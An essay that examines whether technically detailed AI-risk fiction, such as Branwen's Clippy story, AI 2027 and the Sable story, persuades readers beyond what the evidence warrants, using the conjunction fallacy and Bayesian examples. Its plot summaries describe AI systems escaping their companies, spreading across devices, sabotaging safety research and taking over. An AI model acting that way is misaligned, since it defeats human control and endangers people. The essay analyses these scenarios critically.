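# Does technical realism make AI fiction too persuasive?

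## What is realistic AI fiction, and why might its realism be a problem?

Realistic AI fiction is fiction about artificial intelligence written to be consistent with known technology and institutions. Some writers offer it as a forecast, others only as an illustration. Unlike most stories about thinking machines, it features AI companies with security teams and nervous executives, quantities of computing power, dates, and references to published research. Much of the best-known work comes from people who worry that advanced AI could escape human control and want to show others how that might happen.

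A passage near the start of Gwern Branwen's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) shows the technique. A researcher at an invented company, MoogleBook, starts an experimental training run and keeps it below 50,000 petaflop-days, the point at which an international reporting rule applies. (One petaflop-day is a day's work for a machine doing a thousand trillion operations a second.) The rule is meant to prevent a repeat of an earlier accident that took an estimated 75,000 or more lives. Branwen also names the chips and links the technical terms to real papers. The plot doesn't need most of this detail, but the figures make the author seem to know how such experiments run, and they answer an objection (wouldn't somebody have noticed?) before a reader raises it.

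In a discussion of the story on LessWrong, a forum for debating AI and rationality, Branwen described wanting first-time readers to take the jargon for "made up technobabble" and then discover, on a second look, that there were papers behind it. So the web page hides its links until the reader reaches the end, then shows them all at once. One reader reported "mild existential terror" at the number of links. Another called them a Gish gallop, the debating trick of piling up more claims than an opponent can answer.

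Deciding between those reactions takes work, even for people who know the field. One commenter picked one link, on a phrase about learning "implicit tree search" like the game-playing program MuZero, and objected that MuZero's designers had built the search in by hand. Another replied that the network trains on the results of that search and might learn to imitate it internally. The first answered that the paper gave no evidence of this. Their exchange covered one phrase among dozens, and most readers presumably check none. Rob Bensinger, who thought the Gish gallop charge unfair to Branwen, said he would have respected it if the critic had looked up a few references and shown where they fail before arguing that the sense of realism is a trick.

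### Three works and what their authors claim for them

In Branwen's story, the experimental system reads old web text about a paperclip-making AI called Clippy, begins to treat itself as Clippy, and copies itself out of the company through a badly written website. It steals cryptocurrency, buys computing power, spreads to about a billion devices and destroys humanity within roughly a month. Branwen claims little for the story, subtitling it a fictional short story and offering it in the preface as a way to "stretch your imagination" about a hard takeoff, a very fast rise from ordinary software to overwhelming power, using only effects that researchers already knew of. Branwen gives no probability or date, and sets the story in "A.D. 20XX" under headings that mark elapsed time from one second to one century.

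The substantive claim is that known mechanisms would be enough, but the supporting detail is uneven. A commenter on LessWrong complained that the story gave too little detail about how a program that controls the internet goes on to make things in the physical world, the step that had always seemed most doubtful. Branwen answered critics of that step by pointing to the nuclear war and the synthesized plagues, which the story mentions only briefly.

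*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, dates its events. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own AI research, and it splits into a "race" ending and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending. In the race ending, a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task arrives in December 2027. According to a footnote, OpenBrain's data centres in late 2025 have the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip) and have cost $100 billion so far.

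Realistic AI fiction mixes real quantities with invented ones. AI 2027 estimates that training GPT-4, a real OpenAI model, took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and gives 10²⁷ for Agent-0, a model from the fictional company OpenBrain. Branwen's story invents a treaty with a reporting limit that works out at about 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations and looks as exact as the GPT-4 figure. OpenAI released GPT-4 a year after the story, having used almost five times that many operations to train it, and no such treaty existed to require a report.

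Of the three works, *AI 2027* makes the strongest claims. Its website describes the scenario as the team's "best guess" and their goal as "predictive accuracy". The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and technical appendices support it. Eli Lifland, one of the five authors, said in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, that they wrote it because people kept talking about some sort of AI takeover without working out what it would look like. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the material to make it engaging, and the team credits him with the fun parts.

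AI 2027 hedges just as explicitly. It calls its task impossible, compares it to predicting the course of a third world war, and presents the result as one of many possible futures. It also warns that everything after 2026 is much less well grounded. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in his introduction, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, that he hoped the story would "rhyme with reality".

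*AI 2027* has carried a note about its title since November 2025. The note explains that at publication, 2027 was the authors' single most likely year for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across the board), while their median estimates were somewhat later. Someone who spreads their expectations over two decades might give even the most likely year a probability of only 10 or 15%. Forecasters dispute how probable the whole scenario is, and even its genre is unsettled. The Star's column *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) calls it a "forecast" in the headline and a "detailed fictional scenario" in the text.

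Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares include a story as the second of three parts in their book-length argument, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In it, a company called Galvanic trains a reasoning model, Sable, that escapes and brings about human extinction. In *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, they write that the scenario "isn't a prediction". Each choice in it may look plausible alone, but it doesn't take many to make the whole path very unlikely. They do predict the destination, because they think nearly all paths lead there. In a list of short answers on the same site, they add that the story's ending is their best guess at what is physically possible.

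In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, critics at the AI company Mechanize say they looked for evidence in Yudkowsky and Soares's book and found vague theory illustrated by parables, plus one whole part of fiction. Yudkowsky and Soares answer a version of this objection in *Why did you pick this setup?*, where they rest their case on the arguments in Part I and treat the story as illustration.

They also call their story "more plausible, and thus less realistic", since they expect the real future to be full of odd details that readers would find hard to believe in fiction. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* they explain that they slowed Sable's rise because a sudden leap would have seemed less plausible to readers, though they consider one entirely plausible themselves. As an example of real events that sound implausible, they cite a headline about Elon Musk's company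 xAI, which released a pornographic anime companion and won a Defense Department contract while its chatbot was identifying as Adolf Hitler. They suspect that people wouldn't have believed this if it had been in the book.

AI in Context explain in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that they changed Sable for their video version partly to bring it closer to current systems. In the book, Sable reasons in raw numerical vectors, which the most powerful models of the time did not do. Changes like these probably make a story easier to accept, but they don't obviously make it more likely to come true.

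### Verisimilitude and some other terms

Technical verisimilitude is the appearance of truth that plausible technical detail gives a story, whether or not the detail is evidence for anything. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) quote a line from Gilbert and Sullivan's comic opera *The Mikado*. The courtier Pooh-Bah explains that he added "corroborative details intended to give artistic verisimilitude to an otherwise bald and unconvincing narrative." The narrative he gave the emperor described an execution that never took place. The emperor also receives a death certificate that Pooh-Bah signed and swore to as coroner, according to an encyclopedia entry on the opera.

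That certificate is the closest thing in the opera to a footnote. It looks like independent evidence, but it comes from one of the people telling the story. A link to a published paper is much better evidence, because somebody else wrote the paper and readers can check it. But the paper supports only one component of the story, such as the claim that a certain kind of network can learn a certain skill. It gives little support to the claim that this component will combine with forty others in the order the author has chosen.

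Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios could stimulate the imagination, establish that an outcome is feasible and help set bounds on its probability. But they objected to using scenarios as the main way to judge how probable something is, and wrote that scenarios often provide "illusory insight". For example, a lawyer who adds a guessed motive may strengthen a case by making it more coherent, even though the addition can only lower the probability of the whole account.

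A few other terms are needed to state the problem exactly:

- Credence is the probability that a person gives to a claim, from 0 to 100%.
- A bare outcome is an event stated without any account of how it comes about, such as "AI will surpass humans at every cognitive task by 2030".
- A scenario is an outcome together with a particular sequence of events leading to it, such as OpenBrain's progress, in the race ending, from Agent-0 to superintelligence in December 2027.
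- Narrative transportation is absorption in a story, with attention, imagery and feeling directed at its events.

An outcome can happen even if every scenario written about how it would happen turns out to be wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this when they defend the outcome but disclaim the particular path to it. Readers therefore can't refute the outcome by finding a mistake in one scenario, or judge its probability by how gripping the scenario is.

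### Imagining, believing and caring

A story can change what readers can imagine, what they think is likely, and what they care about. These changes often happen together, but one can happen without the others.

After reading Branwen's story, someone who had never considered how an AI system might leave its company's computers can picture one route: the system trains on live websites and exploits a security flaw in one of them. They can imagine this without thinking an escape any likelier than before. But a reader who had put the chance near zero only because they couldn't think of a route has some reason to raise that estimate after learning of a feasible one.

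Fiction can also change how much readers care about a risk without changing how likely they think it is. A reader might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% both before and after reading a story, but only afterward think that 5% is worth a donation or a change of career. This reader hasn't made an error about probability. The story may have made them think about what the 5% stands for, which people can fail to do even when they have known a number for years.

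Branwen's stated aim, in his preface, is to help readers imagine, while *AI 2027* openly aims to influence what they believe, although its authors also value the exercise for raising questions they hadn't considered. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that for some people the danger "feels a lot more real" once they vividly imagine one path to ruin. This could mean that these people think the danger is more probable, or that they feel more strongly about it without changing their estimate. A survey that finds readers more worried after a story therefore doesn't show that they now think the event more probable.

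### The two questions

Does plausible technical detail, together with absorption in a story, raise readers' confidence in the depicted future by more than the story's information justifies? The justified change is the warranted update, and any increase beyond it is overshoot. The warranted update is usually not zero, since a carefully researched scenario may well contain things its readers didn't know.

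The other question is whether realism weakens science-fiction dismissal, which means rejecting a claim about AI because it resembles science fiction, without examining the claim. Compute figures and recognisable companies might make a story seem less like science fiction and give a sceptic specific claims to examine. But presenting those claims in a story also makes it easy for a sceptic to dismiss them as fiction. Resemblance to fiction is a poor guide to what will happen. Yudkowsky and Soares recall experts saying in 2021, a year before ChatGPT, that AI would not master human language any time soon.

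Both questions affect practical decisions, and realistic AI fiction has spread well beyond people who study AI risk. In 2026, the investment-research firm Citrini wrote a memo as though from 2028. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a $20 million loss. It is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 5%. A manager whose evidence supports a 2% chance, but who believes 10% after reading a gripping scenario, will buy it and on average waste money. If the evidence supports 10% and the manager dismisses the subject as science fiction, the company goes without a precaution worth twice its price.

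## How far should a plausible story change what a reader believes?

How far a story should change a belief depends on whether the belief is about the whole scenario or only its outcome, because the same story can justify very different levels of confidence in each.

Under the conjunction rule, two events together cannot be more probable than either one alone, because every future in which both A and B happen is also a future in which A happens. The probability of both is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given that A has happened. A longer chain works the same way, with each step's probability judged on the assumption that all the earlier steps happened.

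Suppose a story about AI has ten steps, and a reader thinks each is 80% likely given the ones before. Multiplying those probabilities gives the whole story about an 11% chance of happening. Even at 90% per step, the chance is only about 35%. So a reader can find every step believable and still have to conclude, from their own estimates, that the story probably won't happen.

A reassuring story also becomes less likely with each uncertain event it depends on. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, imagines someone who isn't worried about nanotechnological war because they expect a UN commission to develop the technology first and stop it spreading until there is a shield against every accident and attack. That reassurance depends on every one of those steps succeeding.

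The scenario's 11% is a minimum for the outcome, because the outcome could also come about by other routes. Together, those routes can add a lot to the probability. If seven independent events each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 52%, and people tend to guess too low in such cases. Yudkowsky treats human extinction as one of these cases, since any of several causes could bring it about, including some that nobody has foreseen. A storyteller has to pick one cause, though, and Yudkowsky admits that a list of alternatives makes for an "awkward and unpoetic-sounding prophecy".

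How far a story should change a reader's beliefs also depends on which steps the outcome needs. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI systems kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. Eli Lifland said on AXRP that the team considered the result overdetermined once people had handed everything to misaligned systems (systems whose goals differ from what people want), and that the weapon was just the mechanism they settled on. A reader who finds the weapon far-fetched can reject that step and still consider the outcome nearly as probable, but rejecting the misalignment would remove most of the danger.

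### What a coherent story is evidence for

A reader should learn less from seeing one possible path in a story if an author could easily have written the same story even if no workable path existed. For example, people write coherent stories about time travel.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a feasible path to some AI catastrophe exists. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The reader thinks the catastrophe is 20% likely if there is a path and impossible if there isn't, so its overall probability is 2%. The reader then reads a coherent story about the catastrophe, and estimates that an author would manage to write one 80% of the time if a path exists and 40% of the time if none does. Because the story is twice as likely if a path exists, the odds of a path rise from 1:9 to 2:9, or about 18%. The probability of the catastrophe therefore rises from 2% to about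 3.6%.

Now suppose that experts have searched the story for a step that can't work and found none. Perhaps 40% of stories would pass this search if a path exists, but only 5% if none does. The likelihood ratio is now eight, the odds that a path exists become 8:9, and the reader's credence in the catastrophe should rise to about 9.4%.

| What the reader has seen | How many times likelier if a path exists | Credence that a path exists | Credence in the outcome |
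|---|---|---|---|
| No story | – | 10% | 2% |
| A coherent story | 2 | 18% | 3.6% |
| A story that survived expert checking | 8 | 47% | 9.4% |
| Conclusive proof of a path | no limit | 100% | 20% |

These are the warranted updates for this reader. Someone who starts from the same beliefs and puts the probability at 15% after reading the unchecked story has overshot by about 11 percentage points. No story that bears only on whether a path exists can justify going above 20%, however well it's made, because events may not follow a path even if it exists.

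People who already accept that a path exists have much less to learn from the story. If the reader had started out 90% confident that one exists, their credence in the catastrophe would already have been 18%, and even the checked story would raise it only to 19.7%. An AI safety researcher is therefore less justified than a newcomer in becoming much more worried after reading a gripping scenario.

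But a fact in a story deserves the same weight it would have in a table of figures. If a reader learns from *AI 2027* how much computing power it took to train GPT-4, that may bear on the 20% as well as the 10%.

### Authors keep the details that fit

The eightfold figure assumes that an author wrote one story and handed it to the checkers. But authors usually drop the details that fail, keep the ones that fit, and revise the next draft to address the checkers' objections.

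Suppose the author makes ten independent attempts and publishes one that gets through. With the same 40% and 5% chances for each attempt, at least one gets through 99% of the time if a path exists and 40% of the time if none does. The published story is then only about two and a half times as likely if a path exists as if none does, so the reader should end up at 4.3% instead of 9.4%, even if the text is word for word the same.

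Real revisions aren't independent attempts, and sometimes an objection leads an author to a path that works. Still, it matters whether the checkers could have stopped the story or only improved it. The comments on drafts of *AI 2027* probably removed many errors, but a reader can't tell from the number of comments alone how the authors would have reacted to a flaw they couldn't fix.

Failed drafts are also evidence, if writers disclose them. Lifland told AXRP that the team spent a while on a version of the hopeful ending that would still work if making AI safe took much longer than a two- or three-month slowdown. They couldn't find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic, and the ending they published needs humanity to be lucky in several places. Using the earlier figures of 80% and 40%, the chance of such a failure is 20% if a robust way out exists and 60% if none does. A reader who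 had thought it 50% likely that one exists should therefore drop to 25%.

Some details stay in a scenario partly because they are tedious to change. While the AI 2027 team was writing, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) moved from 2027 to 2028. Scott Alexander explained at the launch, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, that they kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year and because it "would be annoying to change". Lifland said much the same about the speed of the takeoff, whereas the computing figures were easy to adjust late on. The computing figures may therefore follow the team's beliefs more closely than the dates do, although most people remember the dates.

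### Fictional evidence and the multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote the story of Sable, argued against learning about the future from fiction in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He wrote it after too many conversations in which he mentioned advanced AI and people replied with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. His main objection is that an author has to choose one version of events, while a forecaster can assign probabilities to several or say "I don't know". To show what a story that kept this uncertainty would look like, he describes a hero who enters an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%. A real author picks one weapon and settles every other detail the same way, so the reader gets many separate guesses presented as a single story.

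He also objects to the starting point such a story gives people. He calls the suggestion that AI will put us in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, a 100-bit proposition, meaning that it starts as one possibility among 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Each bit of evidence doubles a claim's odds, so 98 bits would raise the odds to about one to four, and a handful more would make the claim nearly certain. Almost all the evidence is therefore needed just to show that the idea deserves a yes-or-no discussion, and people who start from a film begin that discussion without it.

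This counts more heavily against Hollywood than against *AI 2027*, which did at least some of the searching. For example, *AI 2027* lists hypotheses about what a misaligned AI would want and puts the one it rates most likely into the story. Yudkowsky's essay leaves room for giving such choices some weight. In an argument about whether brain-computer interfaces would make people much cleverer, someone cited Tunç Blumenthal, a technologically advanced but not very powerful character in Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*. Yudkowsky protested that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware, then realised that Blumenthal didn't exist and that there was only Vinge's decision to write him that way, which might or might not have reflected Vinge's best forecast.

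Readers of the scene in which OpenBrain's AI seems to be sabotaging safety research learn that some well-informed people thought this likely enough to write down, but they haven't observed an AI sabotaging anything. How much the scene should change their beliefs depends on those people's record and reasons, not on how well it is written.

In 2016 Yudkowsky warned about a mistake in the opposite direction, in a Facebook post that others republished as *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. On Silver's figures he then had a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 74%.

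Yudkowsky thinks the main mistake here is failing to imagine the world in which the earlier stages have already happened. If Trump has been winning for months, Silver was wrong about Republican voters in some way, and the remaining stages should look easier too. People also treat stages as necessary when there are ways around them. And they prefer moderate probabilities, so listing enough stages can make anything look impossible. If each step in the ten-step story has a 95% chance, the scenario has a 60% chance. A cautious reader who lowers each step to 80% probably feels reasonable, but ends up at 11%.

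Some readers objected to calling the method a fallacy. One recalled from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, that the top forecasters routinely multiplied the probabilities of stages and did well. Others complained that the label lets people dismiss any list of stages without finding an error in it, and they thought Yudkowsky had done this to Jeff Kaufman, a blogger who had estimated the odds of cryonics working. Another commenter took a middle position. Kaufman had given roughly a 3% chance that freezing someone and keeping them frozen would go well. In a world where it did go well, cryonics might have become a big, successful industry, which would change most of the later estimates. The commenter thought few people could work this through for some 30 stages.

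Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version of the argument, is milder about Silver. It argues that his low figure in 2015 may have been fine, but that he was wrong to imply that, after four wins, the chance of winning each remaining stage would still be at most 50%.

The rule for multiplying probabilities is a theorem, so any real disagreement has to be about the probabilities being multiplied. Readers who judge a gripping story as a whole will probably overestimate how likely it is, while those who estimate each step separately can arrive at a figure that is far too low.

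### The dispute over *AI 2027*

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, published in May 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus admired the scenario's writing and mostly approved of its attempt to spur people to act, but he called it "a house of improbable longshots". It reminded him of the Linda problem, in which Tversky and Kahneman showed that people will rate a woman as more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. He argued that a serious analysis would have put a probability on each longshot. His own rough estimate assumed eight necessary and independent conditions, each with a 5% chance, which he thought generous. The probability of all eight is about 4 in 100 billion.

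The Linda comparison is fair when applied to the full scenario. The race ending closes with human-like creatures sitting in offices all day and approving of readouts, and nobody should assign that a sizeable probability.

The calculation is much weaker. Marcus assumed for simplicity that the eight conditions were independent, but an AI that can do the work of a research team makes the next, better AI more likely. If each condition were 50% likely given the earlier ones, the total would be 0.4%. At 80% it would be 17%. The result therefore depends heavily on a number that Marcus picked for the sake of argument. He does give reasons to doubt particular steps. He points out that the field has a long record of late deliveries, including the driverless cars that were supposed to be everywhere by 2017 and had reached about ten cities. That record is a good reason to expect delay, but it doesn't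 justify 5% in particular. A delayed step may still happen, and Marcus himself wouldn't promise that AGI won't arrive within ten years.

In *Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'* (2025), a LessWrong reader went through the story line by line. The reader found most scenes to be sober extrapolations of the scene before, but counted three or four places where "sci-fi technology" came in, such as an AI inventing a language better than any human one. A few unlikely steps can lower the probability of a long story more than all the other steps combined. Forty steps that are each 99% likely have a 67% chance of all happening, while three steps that are each 30% likely have less than a 3% chance.

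The usual reply to Marcus is that the authors never claimed every detail would come true. Lifland told AXRP in August 2026 that they aimed for as much plausibility as the level of detail allowed. They wrote what they thought most likely on the large questions, such as the speed of progress, whether the AI would be misaligned and how far governments would get involved. They also filled in smaller details that they knew were improbable. For example, they gave perhaps a 10 or 20% chance to the particular goals that their AI ends up with, though those were their best guess.

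This is a reasonable defence, but it asks a lot of readers, who have to work out for themselves which parts of a smooth narrative carry the authors' confidence. Marcus found some of the answer in an appendix. Of the three forecasts there for superhuman coding (two from individuals and one from a team), only one gave even a 50% chance of it by 2027. He counted this against the story, because nobody would guess it from the thriller-like main text. It also means that the authors hadn't claimed the certainty he was attacking. (Other critics went after the model behind those forecasts.)

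### Why the likeliest path is too fast

Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explained in *Thoughts on AI 2027* (9 April 2025) why the story moves faster than its authors expected the world to. They wrote it by choosing the most plausible next step at each point. This method leaves out setbacks, because each one is unlikely at any given step. Over many steps, though, something will probably go wrong, as it does in most house renovations.

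The *AI 2027* team illustrated this with numbers a few weeks after the launch, in reply to a writer whose alternative scenario included a market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and mass protests. If each of these has a 30% chance, none belongs in a story made up of likely events. But if they are independent, there is a 66% chance that at least one happens. Lifland made the same point on AXRP about wilder events. An event with a 3% chance each month is never the most likely development that month, yet it has about a two-in-three chance of happening at least once over three years.

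Surprises can also speed up progress, but Harms argued that a hardware breakthrough can't bring AGI forward by as much as a war or firm regulation can delay it. Adding a few odd events would make a scenario more lifelike but less likely to come true, since those particular events probably won't be the ones that occur.

The most likely year for AGI can fall well before the median. A forecaster might give AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 15% in 2027, 12% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spread the other 50% over later decades. The most likely year is then 2027, but the median is the end of 2030, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 is just 20%. Harms noted that the curves on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold had a similar shape in April 2025, with a peak around the end of 2027 and a median in 2031. Alexander gave readers almost the same advice at the launch when he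 suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that there was about a one in five chance of events moving faster than the story.

Harms also predicted, correctly, that people would look back and call the scenario too fast, and he wished the authors had said so more prominently. Later in 2025, Taylor Lunt's *My AI Predictions for 2027* called the authors "way off". One of the team replied that they all agreed timelines were longer than 2027. Several newspapers then reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his predicted date for the end of humanity. In January 2026, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected that some of these articles had exaggerated the change by comparing the authors' old most likely year with a new median.

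### Where the forecasts stood in November 2026

But according to the same post, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had moved from 2028 at the launch to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. A month later, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised that figure to about 75% in July.

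Forecasts then moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that by April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The big shift came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

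Their main evidence came from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The team calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November. Other methods gave similar or slightly later dates. A simple model by Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff, also pointed to a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming that software improvements alone could sustain an intelligence explosion. Extrapolating from how much AI companies' staff say the tools speed up their work gave mid-2028.

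Marcus had expected AI agents that help with AI research to remain in a demo phase "for years", but eighteen months later they were speeding up the research at a leading company. As with Silver's forecast by March 2016, an early step that seemed unlikely has happened, perhaps somewhat late, and the later steps need new estimates that take it into account. Eight independent 5% chances no longer describe the problem, if they ever did. The full race ending is still very improbable, since it also requires a Chinese theft of a particular model, a committee vote, a sham treaty between two misaligned AIs and much else.

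None of this makes the story itself better evidence than it was in April 2025. A reader who raised their probability of superhuman AI by the end of 2027 from 5% to 60% because the story felt real went too far at the time, even if superhuman AI arrives on schedule. The METR estimate that now supports a figure in that range was published a year and a half later.

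## Why can a detailed scenario seem more likely than its outcome?

A story can seem more likely as its author adds events, even though each added event can only make the whole story less likely. Judging a combination of events more probable than one of its parts is a mistake that Tversky and Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy. They tested more than 3,000 people on dozens of problems and repeatedly found the mistake among students, doctors and professional forecasters. But they had designed the problems to elicit it, and warned that their results don't show how common it is in ordinary life.

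Their best-known problem describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a student she read philosophy, worried about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Of 142 students at the University of British Columbia, 85% thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller.

Tversky and Kahneman thought people were judging how much Linda resembles the typical feminist bank teller, which is easier than judging probability. Another group ranked the same descriptions by resemblance, and their average ranking was almost identical to the ranking by probability (a correlation of 0.98). When the researchers removed the character sketch and described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, nearly everyone got the answer right.

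Even people who knew the subject made this mistake. The researchers gave 103 hospital doctors problems such as a woman with a blood clot in the lung, which typically causes shortness of breath and very rarely causes partial paralysis. Across the cases, the doctors ranked a combination such as "shortness of breath and partial paralysis" as more likely than the unusual symptom alone 91% of the time, even with both options on the same list.

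Statistical training helped a little. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% still made the mistake about Linda when they rated both statements side by side. When each person saw only one of the statements, training made no difference, because nothing prompted them to use what they knew.

### Adding a cause or a motive

In a story, one event usually leads to the next, whereas Linda's feminism doesn't explain her job at the bank. That link can mislead people even without a character sketch. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about Mr F., a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. In another version, which paired Mr F.'s heart attack with the age of an unrelated Mr G., only 29% made the mistake.

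Motives have a similar effect. In one problem, the police are investigating Mr P., a mild-mannered importer with a conviction for smuggling, and students ranked what they might find by likelihood. One group's list included the statement that he had killed one of his employees, and 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. For another group, the statement added that he did it "to prevent him from talking to the police", and 50% ranked it above drug addiction. The version with a motive covers fewer cases, because he might have killed an employee for another reason, such as revenge or self-defence.

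Tversky and Kahneman concluded from several problems like this that people tend to judge an event more probable when given a motive or cause that explains it reasonably well, seems fairly likely in itself and wouldn't have occurred to them straight away. Much of the detail in realistic AI fiction fits that description. In Branwen's story, for example, staying just under the reporting limit is something a researcher might do, it explains the lack of outside scrutiny, and few readers would have thought of it.

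Their explanation is that people find it easier to judge whether an effect would follow from a cause than how likely the two are to occur together. The first judgment is often high, and it raises the second without simply replacing it. Students who made the mistake about heart attacks estimated on average that 45% of men were both over 55 and had had a heart attack, while others estimated the rate among men over 55 at 59%.

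This could matter a lot in a long story. Readers judge whether each scene follows from the one before, and a competent author makes sure that it does. A reader who has thought "yes, probably" ten times has judged ten conditional probabilities. To estimate how likely the whole story is, the reader would have to multiply them, and nothing about reading prompts that.

### Floods, Poland and oil

Two of the studies used forecasts of real events. In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 UBC students to rate the chances of possible events in 1983, using nine categories from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. For one event, half the students judged the chance of a massive flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The rest judged the chance of an earthquake in California causing a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people.

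In July they put similar questions to 115 people at the Second International Congress on Forecasting in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year.

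| Who judged | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Flood: 2.2% | Earthquake causing a flood: 3.1% | 1.4 |
| Forecasters | Break in relations: 0.14% | Invasion of Poland and a break in relations: 0.47% | 3.4 |
| Forecasters | 30% fall in US oil consumption: 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices and a 30% fall in consumption: 0.36% | 1.6 |

(The percentages are geometric means, a kind of average that a few very high answers don't dominate.)

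The changes are small in percentage points, but the ratio matters more when people plan for rare disasters. The forecasters' average rose by a third of a point, from near the 0.1% category to near the 0.5% category. If a break in relations would cost a company $10 billion, an estimate of 0.14% justifies spending up to $14 million to avoid the loss, and 0.47% justifies up to $47 million. The company would be willing to spend more than three times as much to guard against the narrower danger.

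Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the oil question had a smaller effect than the Polish one because anyone who reads about a huge fall in oil consumption thinks of high prices anyway. If that's right, scenarios sway people most when they include a cause people wouldn't have thought of, which is unfortunately also when people have the most to learn from them.

Different people judged each version, so no forecaster contradicted themselves. Readers of a story also usually see only one version. Someone who opens *AI 2027* has rarely written down a probability for the outcome alone beforehand, and never sees a version with fewer steps. Tversky and Kahneman thought that testing separate groups was more realistic, because a doctor or political analyst normally considers one event and has no reason to compare it with a broader one.

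The two averages can't both be right, but comparing them doesn't show which is wrong. Perhaps the students who read only about a flood thought of rivers and storms, forgot about earthquakes, and gave a figure that was too low. In that case, mentioning the earthquake partly corrected the omission. Still, anyone who puts the chance of an earthquake and a deadly flood at 3.1% has to put the chance of a deadly flood from any cause at least that high.

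These results are one reason Tversky and Kahneman objected to using scenarios as the main way to judge probability, though they saw other uses for them. They also thought the method favours outcomes that need a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, over equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing.

### Is it really a fallacy?

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thought that people's judgment about Linda wasn't an error. In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991), he pointed out that many statisticians use "probability" only for how often something happens in a long run of cases. The mathematician Richard von Mises wrote that the probability of a single event "has no meaning at all for us". On that view, there is no correct probability that Linda is a bank teller, so people's judgments of it can't be wrong.

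Readers of AI scenarios can use this defence too, but an AI takeover would be a single event, so a frequentist would have to reject every estimate of its probability, including the low ones. People deciding whether to pay for a precaution need some estimate. Gigerenzer also grants that choosing the feminist bank teller breaks the rules of Bayesian probability, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief, as AI forecasts do.

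Gigerenzer's experimental argument is more damaging. The psychologist Klaus Fiedler repeated the Linda problem in 1988, and 91% of people made the mistake in one experiment and 83% in another. When he instead asked how many out of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, and how many were bank tellers and active feminists, only 22% made the mistake, and 17% did when the total was a number other than 100. Gigerenzer concluded that people handle frequencies well, and that a habit of judging by resemblance couldn't explain such a large drop.

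Tversky and Kahneman had already found something similar in their health survey, where the error rate fell from 65% to 25% when they asked about numbers of men instead of percentages. They thought that picturing 100 individual men helps people notice that those who are over 55 and have had heart attacks are all among those who have had heart attacks.

Another objection is that people who see "bank teller" next to "bank teller and feminist" might take the shorter phrase to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule this out by changing the shorter phrase to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% of people still rated the combination higher. That is well below the original 85%, so misreading may account for part of the original result.

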